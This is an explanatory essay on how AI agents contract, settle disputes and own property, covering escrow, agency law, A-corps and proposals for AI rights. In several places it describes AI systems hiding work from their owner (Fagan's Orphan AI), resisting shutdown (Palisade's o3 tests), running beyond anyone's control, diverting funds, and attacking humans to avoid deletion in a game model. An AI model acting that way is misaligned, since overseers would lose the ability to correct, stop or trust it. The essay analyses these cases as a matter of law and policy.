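Ye and Tan propose giving each job a machine-readable contract with seven parts: the input, the required output, the tools the agent may use, resource limits, a time limit, success criteria and conditions for stopping. Each success criterion has a weight. For example, labelling every photograph might count for 0.6 and passing an accuracy test for 0.4, and the agent would need a total of 1 to fulfil the contract. After each action, a monitor outside the agent adds up the resources used and halts the agent if it has reached a limit. An agent that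 hands work to others must divide its own budget among them, so delegating can't increase the total.

The monitor can't stop a model in the middle of a call, because it receives the count of tokens used (the units of text that models process) only when the call ends. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

In another experiment, pairs of agents wrote and tested code for 70 programming problems. One set of runs had a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision. The other had no token limit and up to six rounds. With the tighter limits, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The number of problems solved fell from 42 (60.0%) to 37 (52.9%), a difference small enough to be chance.

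The token limit can't have caused the savings, because the average was so low and the runs varied so little that none can have reached 50,000 tokens. The agents must have saved tokens because they had a cap on rounds and calls and a running count of their remaining budget. If the stricter rules caused the five lost solutions, the looser rules used about 436,000 more tokens for each extra solution.

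An Agent Contract limits one side's agent but, despite its name, doesn't bind two traders to each other. The only penalty is to halt the agent. Ye and Tan point out that most agents exist for a single task, so there is no agent left to punish afterwards. If the monitor halts the seller's agent after it has labelled 6,000 photographs, the retailer still has no dataset and needs the escrow to get its money back.

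### Delivery under a licence

The finished dataset is a digital file, so software can swap it for the payment in a single step. *Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) proposes a protocol for agents to license data and other intellectual property to one another. When one agent requests material, the other offers licence terms in a standard format, and they can negotiate. The buyer's agent accepts by creating a blockchain token that records the terms, and pays if the terms require it. The seller's agent can deliver the file at the same moment, so neither side has to go first.

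The protocol tries to combine enforcement by software with enforcement by law. Muttoni and Zhao's example licence includes a 5% royalty on resale or reuse, which software could collect automatically if the resale happens on the blockchain. The licence also names a governing law, a jurisdiction and a way to resolve disputes, which matter when a breach happens off the blockchain. For example, if the retailer uses the photographs to train a model that the licence doesn't allow, it does so on its own computers, and the seller has to discover and prove the breach.

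The paper's code, a simplified illustration, has the buyer pay before delivery and includes no step for testing the file or refunding the payment. Two agents can't give themselves legal standing by agreeing that they have it, although Muttoni and Zhao write that the legal terms create "legal personhood for agents".

### What a program can't see

A simultaneous exchange guarantees that the retailer gets a file, but the labels in it may be wrong. A smart contract can act only on information that reaches the blockchain, and services called oracles report outside facts to it. The program can verify which oracle sent a report, but not whether the report is true. If the retailer had ordered jackets, the program could confirm that a delivery notice carried the courier's signature, but it couldn't check what was in the parcel.

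Digital work is easier to check. A program can open all 10,000 files and reject duplicates and missing labels. To test accuracy, it needs some labels known to be right. Suppose a person labels a random sample of 100 photographs, and the program releases the money if at least 95 of the seller's labels match the person's. A dataset with 90% accuracy would pass about 6% of the time, and one with 97% accuracy would fail about 8% of the time. A larger sample would reduce both error rates but cost more.

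The seller can also pass the test without serving its purpose. It could supply 10,000 slightly different photographs of the same jacket, all with correct labels. A stricter test would catch this, but only if someone had anticipated the tactic, which is the problem of incomplete contracts again.

### Program, judge model or arbitrator

A language model acting as judge, or a human arbitrator, can consider what the terms were for.

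| | Automatic check | Judge model | Human arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing once someone has written the test | Low for each ruling | High, in fees and time |
| Typical error | Misses anything outside the test | Misreads the terms, or falls for a misleading file | Misjudges technical evidence |
| Reversibility | Only as far as the code allows | Needs a route of appeal | A court can set aside some awards |

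In CT-Bench, the judge model almost never approved a move that the players hadn't agreed on. But applying an agreement about squares on a small board is much easier than deciding whether a dataset is good enough.

Suppose a judge model costs $1 per ruling and is wrong 5% of the time, while an arbitrator costs $2,000 and is wrong 1% of the time. A wrong ruling costs one side the $6,500 in dispute. The expected cost is then $326 with the model and $2,065 with the arbitrator. With these error rates and fees, the arbitrator is cheaper only when more than about $50,000 is in dispute.

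Appeals could improve on both. If the model ruled first and only parties it wrongly ruled against appealed to the arbitrator, the expected cost would fall to about $104. The escrow would have to hold the money until the appeal deadline. Appeals wouldn't help with a $500 purchase, because nobody would pay $2,000 to appeal.

Some arbitration already combines a model with a human. The AAA's AI Arbitrator handles two-party, documents-only construction disputes if both sides opt in, according to AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026). Mondaq's *Could AI Decide Your Next Dispute* says the model extracts each side's claims and writes a summary, which both sides check for accuracy. The model then drafts a decision for a human arbitrator to review. Even with the model's help, arbitration is slow for a purchase that two agents may have made in minutes. The AAA estimates that the process can shorten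 a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

Courts may not accept rulings that rely too heavily on a model. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the plaintiff accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI, and how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious mistakes.

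### Getting the money back

If the retailer paid by card and finds the bad labels after the escrow has paid out, the card company may reverse the payment under its own rules, without a court. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network. Chargebacks911, which has a commercial interest because it sells help with disputed payments, warns that card networks still lack most of what they need to assign liability and settle disputes over agents' purchases.

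If the retailer paid through a smart contract, the seller can keep the money. An arbitrator can order a refund, and the American Arbitration Association set up a panel for such cases in July 2026 (*AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*, 2026). But a seller that ignores the order will pay only if a court forces it to. One solution is to give the arbitrator control over money still in escrow. The IETF draft *ADRP* (2026) proposes linking rulings to escrow programs in this way. It is not an adopted standard, and such drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them.

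### Agents that nobody operates

Every stage so far has had a company behind each agent, but some blockchain designs would remove the company. Muttoni and Zhao look forward to "full autonomy", in which human input is optional. They argue that human involvement adds transaction costs and makes agents depend on trust.

In practice, blockchain money belongs to whoever has the secret key to an account. An agent could run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Muttoni and Zhao recommend these environments for security and privacy. If the agent generated its key inside one and never revealed it, only the agent, not the person who started it, could spend the money. It might sell datasets, use the income to pay for its own computing time, and keep running after its creator had lost interest.

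Such an agent would control its money in practice but would have no property right in it, because no law would recognise that control. The arrangement would still appeal to a trading partner such as the retailer, which could inspect the agent's code and balance and wouldn't have to worry that an owner might empty the account before a refund was due.

The same feature prevents courts from enforcing orders against the agent. A judge can order a data company to return $6,500 and seize its assets if it refuses, but in this case nobody has the key to hand over. A related 2024 case in a US appeals court concerned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. The court ruled that the service's unchangeable smart contracts were not property that the government could block under sanctions law, because nobody could own them or stop others from using them.

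Mistakes would also be harder to correct. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and took cryptocurrency worth about $50 million. The program had followed its code exactly. Investors recovered the money because most of the network agreed to adopt new software that moved it back. Nobody would organise that for a small dispute, such as one over badly labelled photographs. A partly misaligned agent would be worse than a flawed fund, because it might keep making harmful deals when nobody could stop it.

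In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, argues that every action by an agent should trace back to a person who can withdraw its authority at any time. An agent designed to run without an operator would not meet this requirement. Its designer could give an arbitrator a second key that freezes its account, but the arbitrator would then control the agent's money, and its trading partners would have to trust the arbitrator. Even without a second key, a court could order a data centre running the agent to switch it off, though this might not help for long if the agent had copies in other countries.

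## Who is legally bound when agents make a deal

Suppose the retailer's agent and the data company's agent have agreed on a price of $6,500 for the 10,000 labelled photographs, and nobody at either company has read the terms. Whether this is a contract hardly matters if the escrow works, but it does matter if the retailer refuses to pay or the photographs never arrive, and one company wants a court to enforce the deal.

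### A contract nobody read

In most of the United States, a deal between two companies' AI agents can bind both companies even if no human reviewed it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law for states. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and a federal statute on electronic signatures also applies. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which is part of that state's version, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms.

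For this purpose, an electronic agent is a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. The drafters' official comments describe it as a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters foresaw that AI might one day produce programs that learn and change their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

The Act deals only with the objection that no human took part. According to the Alaska Legislature's papers on it, the Act isn't a general contracting statute and doesn't change the substantive rules of contract. PocketLaw's *Automated transaction* reproduces a version under which those rules also determine the terms. So the retailer could still argue that the terms were too vague to enforce, or that the data company's agent lied about the photographs.

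The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL), deals more directly with whose contract it is when agents make a deal. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it. A working paper from UNCITRAL says the law is needed because the actions of some AI systems are hard to explain and to trace to the will of any particular party. According to the railway association CIT, one of the law's main aims is to reduce legal uncertainty and transaction costs.

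Article 7 lets the two companies agree on a procedure for deciding who an automated system's actions are attributed to. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The retailer can't disown an action "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected", in UNCITRAL's words.

Suppose the retailer's agent mistakenly offers $65,000. Under Article 7, that is the retailer's offer. But Article 8 makes an exception for actions the retailer could not reasonably have expected, if the data company knew or should have known that the retailer didn't expect them. This exception is harder to apply when the data company also negotiated through a program. Singapore's Court of Appeal had such a case in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a trading platform led programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The platform reversed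 the trades, but the court held that it had no right to. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended, and found no knowledge of anyone's mistake. That test suits a program with fixed pricing rules better than a language model, because nobody who built the model was thinking about the price of photographs.

Companies that trade often can settle such points in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting standard terms with UNCITRAL, though the May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved. Standard terms help less when two agents deal with each other for the first time and their companies have no prior agreement.

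### Tool, agent or person

Deborah DeMott was the sole reporter for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, an influential summary of the field. In a 2026 article, DeMott argues that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Mik (2026) explains in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that common-law agency is a relationship between two persons. The agent consents to act for the principal, stays under the principal's control, owes the principal loyalty, and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs its own assets to cover them. Software isn't a person, so it can't enter such a relationship. DeMott calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and argues that it remains one however long it works without supervision.

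DeMott would still borrow the doctrine of apparent authority from agency law. If a company presents someone as able to act for it, the doctrine requires the company to honour that person's deals with anyone who reasonably believed this, whatever the company's private instructions were. The same could hold for a company that presents software this way. Mik doubts that the doctrine adds much, since the user of a tool is responsible for it anyway. The doctrine also depends on the other side seeing the company and its software as separate entities, and a customer of an Amazon shopping bot probably thinks of the bot as Amazon. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website. The doctrine would be even harder to apply between two AI agents.

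The law assumes that a principal knows the relevant facts its agent knows, which would be awkward if software were treated as a full legal agent. If the data company's agent had once processed a complaint that 8% of the labels were wrong, the company would count as knowing this even if no employee had seen the complaint. DeMott thinks such a rule could simplify lawsuits over opaque systems. Mik is warier, because whatever a neural network "knows" is spread through its weights and hard to extract.

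Other scholars find more use for agency law. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses it, along with the economics of principals and agents, to analyse what can go wrong when people delegate to AI. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software engineering already addresses several of the concerns behind agency law, arguably better than the law does for human agents. For example, a server that rejects every order above $7,000 enforces an agent's limit more firmly than the threat of a lawsuit enforces an employee's.

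Agency law has also long dealt with agents who stray from their instructions. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* gives the example of a worker hired to move furniture who stops to buy packing tape and a lottery ticket and hits someone's car on the way. Courts decide whether the employer is liable by asking whether the worker was still doing the job. For an AI agent, the job might be defined by the user's prompt, the developer's agreement with the user and the developer's hidden instructions to the model, but the data company can't see the prompt or the hidden instructions.

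Those hidden instructions create a further problem, because they come from someone other than the principal. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent set up by its developer to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. Lee argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law can't deal adequately with developers who have such lasting but concealed influence. The tool approach doesn't remove the influence either. Under that approach, the user must pay the seller and is left to take up the matter with the developer.

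The remaining option is to make the AI a legal person. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against this. An article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Nonhuman legal persons, such as Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have existed for two thousand years, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An AI agent can act in practice without being a legal person, and sometimes no human holds the responsible position.

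If the retailer told its agent to spend at most $7,000 and the agent agreed to pay $7,500, the three approaches would lead to different results.

| Approach | Who owes the $7,500 | What the data company must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The retailer, unless the data company knew or should have known of a mistake | Who was using the agent |
| Agency law | The retailer, if it gave the agent authority or made it look authorised | Who the principal was, and what it did to make the agent look authorised |
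| Personhood | The agent, unless someone else has guaranteed the debt | Whether the agent has $7,500 that a court can seize |

The tool approach leaves the data company with the fewest open questions. Under agency law, a human who claimed authority they lacked would be personally liable for damages, but software with no assets can't pay any. The tool approach also puts the risk on the retailer, which can limit it by capping its agent's spending, rather than on the data company, which can't read the agent's instructions.

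The tool approach is less clearly right for harm to strangers. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor avoid, and that even strict liability for defective products has exceptions of this kind. The approach also works only if someone can identify who was using the tool.

### Who owns what an agent makes

If the agent is a tool, the photographs it buys belong to the retailer, as if an employee had ordered them. Ownership of what an agent creates is harder to determine. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, draws on accession, the old rule that a new thing belongs to whoever owns something prominently connected to it. For example, the owner of a cow owns its calf, and the owner of money in escrow normally owns the interest.

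In Fagan's example, a company called Parent builds Orphan AI to find gaps between patented inventions and tells it to generate profit. Without telling Parent, Orphan AI withholds some discoveries, sets up its own company and sells medical software based on them. Present law would probably prevent it from setting up such a company, since American corporations need human directors or shareholders in control and a company with no members can usually last only briefly. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent creates without instructions. Fagan disagrees and would give Parent both the new company and its profits.

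Accession alone doesn't settle this. When two people's materials end up in one product, the product goes to whoever supplied the more valuable part. Fagan thinks that creating Orphan AI was worth more than anything Orphan AI did later, which favours Parent. But David Hume suggested several other tests for which part of a thing matters most, and one of them, separate and independent existence, favours Orphan AI. Fagan uses incentives to decide between the two. If Parent can't keep the profits, it will invest less in building such systems. Giving Orphan AI a share wouldn't increase the profits, because Orphan AI would run the same code in the same way whoever owned the result. This last step assumes that an AI agent works no harder when it has something to gain.

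Parent is both creator and user, whereas the data company probably rents its model from a developer. A court could take years to decide whether the model or the data company's instructions contributed more to the value of the labelled photographs, so the data company should make sure its contract with the developer gives it ownership of the output.

Even with such a contract, the data company may own less than it expects. American courts accept only human inventors on patents, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author. If an agent generated the photographs with no human contribution, the data company could still sell the files under a contract that forbids the retailer to pass them on, but it would have no copyright to enforce against a stranger who obtained a copy.

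### When nobody can trace the owner

Fagan describes three ways an agent can lose its link to an owner. The owner may misplace it, like a pet without a tag. The agent may create another agent that carries no identifying information. Or someone may cut the link on purpose, perhaps to avoid tax. For instance, an untraceable program that files tax returns for customers could undercut honest competitors because nobody could tax its income.

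In such cases Fagan would often apply first possession, the rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever first takes control of it, as with a wild animal. The agent's location also matters. If it sits on a company's private server that outsiders can't reach, it very likely came from inside the company, so accession gives it to that company. If it has moved to a large cloud service such as Amazon's, Fagan sees no reason to favour Amazon, which did nothing to attract the agent and has no special reason to improve it. Fagan would instead give the agent to the first party to gain decrypted access, who could then sell it to someone with a better use for it.

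Fagan thinks investment suffers little when a careless creator loses an agent in this way, because a creator who doesn't expect the loss builds the agent anyway. A creator who foresaw a 10% chance of losing an agent worth 100 would value it at 90 and wouldn't spend 91 to build it. Companies that run thousands of agents would presumably know how often they lose one.

The rule also gives strangers a reason to break into other people's agents. Hunters on a cloud service can't always tell a lost agent from a private one until they have decrypted it, and current hacking laws and cloud contracts forbid them to try. Fagan notes that these laws and contracts could change. A safer change might require the hunter to announce the find and wait some months for an owner to come forward.

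Suppose the retailer's agent had no traceable owner and never paid the $6,500. Fagan wants somebody to own such agents partly so that somebody bears their liabilities. But if the agent is worth $5,000 and its captor inherits the debt, nobody will have a financial reason to capture it without a bounty of more than $1,500 plus the cost of decryption. Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay bounties when capture costs more than it earns. Declaring the government the owner wouldn't help, because it would still have to catch the agent and would have no competitors pushing it to act quickly.

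### Why agents are hard to count

Both accession and first possession treat an agent as one identifiable thing. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use a story set in 2030 to show how easily this assumption can fail. A person lets Claude speed up a home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults GPT-7 and sends out a group of small Qwen models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access points. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the version of Claude that approved the connection.

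The story could contain one agent, eighteen, or dozens. Copies of the same model may pursue different tasks, while models from different companies may work as one team. A long-running agent may receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original remains, and two copies of it may keep different parts of its memory. Some agents last for years and others for seconds. It would help to know which agents share a goal, but nobody can reliably read an AI system's goals from its weights, and its behaviour can be misleading.

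Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity a court might want to establish. Thin identity links an act to a human who can be held responsible for it. Thick identity identifies a lasting agent with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever decided to misbehave. Thin identity is enough for most sales, because the data company only needs somebody to pay.

Thick identity is meant for cases where no human could reasonably have prevented the harm. If a Wal-Mart employee commits a murder, punishing only Wal-Mart would do little, because the employee could most easily have prevented it. Similarly, the owner of an AI agent can't check every decision it makes without losing the benefit of having it. The argument holds only if agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online in which language models change their behaviour as the legal consequences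 change. ContractSim's compliance prompts reduced breaches, which is also consistent with agents responding to penalties.

Penalties also have to account for whether agents share goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, and Anna takes the blame for everything, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to what Betty did and transfer her savings to Betty before a court can take them. A court would have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, and copies of an AI model could fit either case.

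Some evidence suggests that models draw this line in different places. In shutdown tests by the AI safety group Palisade Research, o3 resisted in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less often when told to let "the machine" shut down than when told to let "yourself" be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when told that this was their only copy.

### A company that AI agents run

*How to Count AIs* proposes counting companies instead of agents. In an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, humans own the company and AI agents manage it. The retailer could set one up to buy its photographs.

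The retailer registers the A-corp and publicly declares its ownership. A later sale of the A-corp takes effect only once it appears in the public record. The A-corp can hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. The retailer puts in some money and gives an AI manager a private key, a secret code that produces signatures anyone can check but nobody else can forge. Whoever holds this key can spend all the A-corp's money and commit it to any contract.

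The manager then issues narrower digital permissions to other agents. One may inspect sample photographs but spend nothing, another may buy up to $100 of software, and a third may sign contracts worth up to $7,000. The manager can withdraw any of these permissions at any time without affecting the others.

The buying agent attaches a certificate to its offer, and the data company's agent checks it against a public registry. Arbel and colleagues expect this to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. The data company's agent doesn't need to check whether it is dealing with the same agent as yesterday. If the registry also lists each agent's limits, an offer of $7,500 fails the check because it exceeds the buying agent's limit. An act counts as the A-corp's, and has legal effect on it, if and only if it has a valid certificate. The A-corp can't argue that an agent went beyond its role, because the law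 doesn't recognize the agent as a separate entity.

If the A-corp breaks the contract, a court can seize its assets. The retailer loses what it put in but normally no more. A court could hold the retailer itself liable if it had underfunded the A-corp, mixed the A-corp's money with its own or ordered the wrongdoing. The records would show which certificate authorised the act and, through that, who issued it.

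For the data company, this is clearer than any of the three approaches in the table, because it would know within a second whether the offer binds anyone. But it could collect only from what the A-corp holds, which might be nothing, whereas under the tool approach it could collect from everything the retailer owns. The data company would therefore want to see the A-corp's balance, or have the $6,500 in escrow, before it started work. Arbel and colleagues prefer limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use the system, but they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

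An A-corp would require new legislation. Delaware, for example, requires every corporate director to be a natural person. Wyoming and Tennessee have made a related exception for decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members govern through software. Those organisations usually run on blockchains and often conceal who takes part. An A-corp would not need a blockchain, and the identity of its owners would be public.

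### Would competition make A-corps coherent?

The registry provides thin identity almost by definition. Arbel and colleagues make a bolder claim about thick identity, that an A-corp will come to act like a single agent with stable goals without anyone having to find out what its many AI managers want. They call A-corps "markets for personal identity".

An AI agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a manager that holds the main key will be careful about which agents it lets spend them. One copy of Claude might have instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other copy research taxis to the airport, and give it more freedom only if it proves reliable. Agents with different goals can still work for the A-corp in exchange for permission to use some of its resources for themselves.

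Managers will make mistakes, but competition is supposed to eliminate badly managed A-corps. If two agents with conflicting goals both get full control of an A-corp, each has a reason to spend the money before the other does, and the money soon runs out. The A-corps that survive will be those whose managers happened to want the same things.

This works for disputes over the main key, but less well for quiet waste. Suppose an A-corp earns 2% a month on its money, but its agents divert 3% of that money each month to their own projects. It shrinks by 1% a month and takes almost six years to lose half its money. If it earns 4%, it keeps growing despite the waste and fails only if competition cuts its margin. Human companies have survived for decades with quarrelling managers and useless departments because they had one good product.

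New entrants weaken selection too. If people set up 1,000 badly organised A-corps a month and each lasts a year, about 12,000 of them are trading at any time, even though they all fail. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and funding costs to limit the numbers. A higher minimum deposit would help and give creditors something to collect, but it would make A-corps too expensive for small jobs.

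A manager's incentive to guard the A-corp's money also depends on how long it expects to need that money. A manager that exists to buy one batch of photographs loses little if the A-corp goes bankrupt the week after. The human owner can also withdraw the money. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner whose AI pursues private goals might empty the A-corp and close it, but they think owners of profitable A-corps may find it worthwhile to let the AI spend a little as it likes.

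An A-corp can also be coherent without being obedient. If its managers all shared one bad goal, it would survive as well as any other as long as it earned money and avoided the courts. The online simulation tests whether a model reacts to penalties, not whether a group of models organises itself. An experiment could assign managers with known goals to a few hundred simulated A-corps, let the A-corps trade for several simulated years, and measure how much money agents divert in those that survive. Without a test like this, the claim about coherence is a plausible conjecture borrowed from the economics of firms.

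One of the three objections Arbel and colleagues answer is that they treat software as human. They reply that they rely only on behaviour. Their argument requires an agent to act in ways that tend to preserve its money, but not to fear losing it. This answers worries about consciousness, but not doubts about whether models' preferences are stable enough for a penalty to have a predictable effect.

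The second objection is that an AI might behave well until its A-corp was rich and then turn on people. They reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp keeps those resources where courts can see and seize them. A legal way to prosper makes a rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps that profit from orderly trade would have reason to resist one. They don't claim this solves alignment. An AI that planned ahead would presumably move its assets out of the courts' reach first.

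The last objection is that A-corps could slowly put most of the economy under AI control. Arbel and colleagues answer that someone will receive the gains from automation anyway, quite possibly a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and pass the money on to people. Humans would keep their votes and could ban A-corps from critical industries. This assumes that voters could still have more political power than whoever held the wealth. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses that algorithms control, because they would be most useful to criminals. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a state could keep such businesses from registering wherever the rules were weakest.

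### Registration

A registry works only if agents use it. Some would register voluntarily, since the data company could refuse to deal with an unregistered buyer. But a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it. Fraudsters will invent credentials, buyers and sellers of illegal goods both prefer secrecy, and many honest businesses would rather not pay for checks. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require agents that take significant actions to present credentials, and businesses to verify them or risk sharing the liability. The human owner's name could stay private in everyday deals, just as a bank can keep a cardholder's identity private until a court asks for it.

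Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to set up registration. One is to require every agent that enters a contract to be registered to a person or company that answers for everything it does. This adds a public record to the tool approach, but it has the same problem with acts that nobody could foresee. The problem grows as instructions get vaguer. For example, an owner who tells an agent only to "go make $1 million" has set almost no limits that a court could apply.

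The alternative is to register the agent as a legal person, like a corporation, with assets in its own name that a court can seize. An A-corp falls between the two, with a human owner on record and a separate fund to pay for breaches. Hadfield and Koh add that either system would change how developers build and release agents, and that some markets, such as law and finance, may also need something like an occupational licence.

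They also ask whether agents should be able to trade their records. If the retailer could sell its A-corp along with five years of prompt payment, it would have a reason to protect that history until the sale. But the buyer might be a fraudster who wanted the reputation to place one large order. The data company's agent could see from the public record of ownership that the A-corp had been sold, if it checked the owner as well as the certificate.

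## What changes if agents own property themselves

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that AI agents should be able to own property, make contracts and sue anyone who harms them. Their main reason is that these rights would make a catastrophic conflict between humans and AIs less likely. The proposal goes further than the A-corp, which they helped devise, because an A-corp has human owners.

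The argument concerns AIs that are partly misaligned, can plan strategically and have moderate power. A moderately powerful AI is too capable for humans to control reliably, but it couldn't defeat them without serious risk to itself.

### How present law could lead to conflict

Under present law, an AI's creator owns it and may change, restrict or delete it. If an AI's goals overlap with its creator's by 40%, the creator would prefer a replacement with 80% overlap. An AI that expects this has reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals after deletion. The police and the government would side with the creator, so the AI has reason to disable them as well. The creator benefits from replacing the AI, but everyone else bears most of the risk of retaliation.

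Salib and Goldstein's model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting AIs down, retraining them or taking total control. For AIs, it means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. In the last column of the table, AIs have a right not to be deleted, so humans can't destroy them but can exploit them by making them work almost entirely for human ends.

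| What each side does | Present law | Right not to be deleted |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack, humans attack or exploit | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 |
| AIs attack, humans leave them alone | AIs 5,000, humans 0 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs don't attack, humans attack or exploit | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 1,500, humans 3,500 |
| Neither side interferes | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

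Under present law, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking earns 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each. The numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. That order depends on the assumptions that a successful attacker takes the loser's resources, that striking first is an advantage, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. The threat of punishment doesn't help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

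A right not to be deleted can prevent conflict in this example. AIs get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, and humans still prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone. But the right has to be worth more than 1,000 to the AIs and still leave humans with more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack yields 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions. If it yields only 3,999, no transfer does. Humans could also repeal the right, and would be tempted to if they expected AIs to become stronger.

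### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Humans and AIs can't solve the problem by signing a contract not to attack each other, because there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Under present law, the AI has no remedy if its customer doesn't pay, and its creator can take whatever it earns. For such contracts to work, the AI needs property rights as well as contract rights. It also needs to be able to sue over deliberate harm, or its trading partners could threaten it instead of offering to pay.

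The model's payoffs for one such trade work like those of the computing swap, except that damages and legal costs replace the fixed payment for cheating.

| One trade | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both perform | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one performs | 0 for that side, 5 for the other | 2 each |
| Neither performs | 1 each | 1 each |

Each trade earns a side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but trade can continue indefinitely unless an attack ends it. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. The choice between attacking and trading then looks like this.

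| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs trade | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the preference for gains now over gains later, and write that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed. But adding trades isn't always enough to make up for discounting. Even an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth more than 5,000 today only if both sides discount by less than 0.06% from one trade to the next. That allows a discount of about 20% a year if they trade daily, but only about 3% if they trade weekly. A risk that trade will end for some other reason has the same effect as discounting.

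The model also sets an attacker's total at 5,000, even if it attacks after years of profitable trade. If attackers could keep what they had already earned, only the loss of future trade would deter them. An AI that expected to need nothing from humans after next year would then have little reason not to attack.

Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, the game has two equilibria, because each side should attack if it expects the other to. If lasting trade is worth 6,000, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting rights early, while humans could still safely exploit AIs. Giving up the profit from exploitation would be a credible sign that humans intended to trade.

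They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Neither case involved a group that was about to become useless to the other.

The model has only one AI player, so it doesn't directly cover trade between AI agents. Its payoffs for a single trade also fit two agents, but when agents trade on behalf of companies, the companies' contracts already change those payoffs. The danger of attack depends on conflicting goals. An AI fully aligned with its creator wouldn't resist replacement, so this argument for giving it property wouldn't apply. Salib and Goldstein note that AIs aligned with rival groups of people could still come into conflict, but those groups could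 trade using their own property and contracts.

### Four ways ownership could raise output

Salib and Goldstein also make an economic case for the same rights, which Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* summarizes. It compares AIs that own nothing to slaves and serfs, and argues that unfree labor reduces effort, discourages invention, puts workers in the wrong jobs and weakens legal accountability. This argument also assumes that the AIs are partially misaligned.

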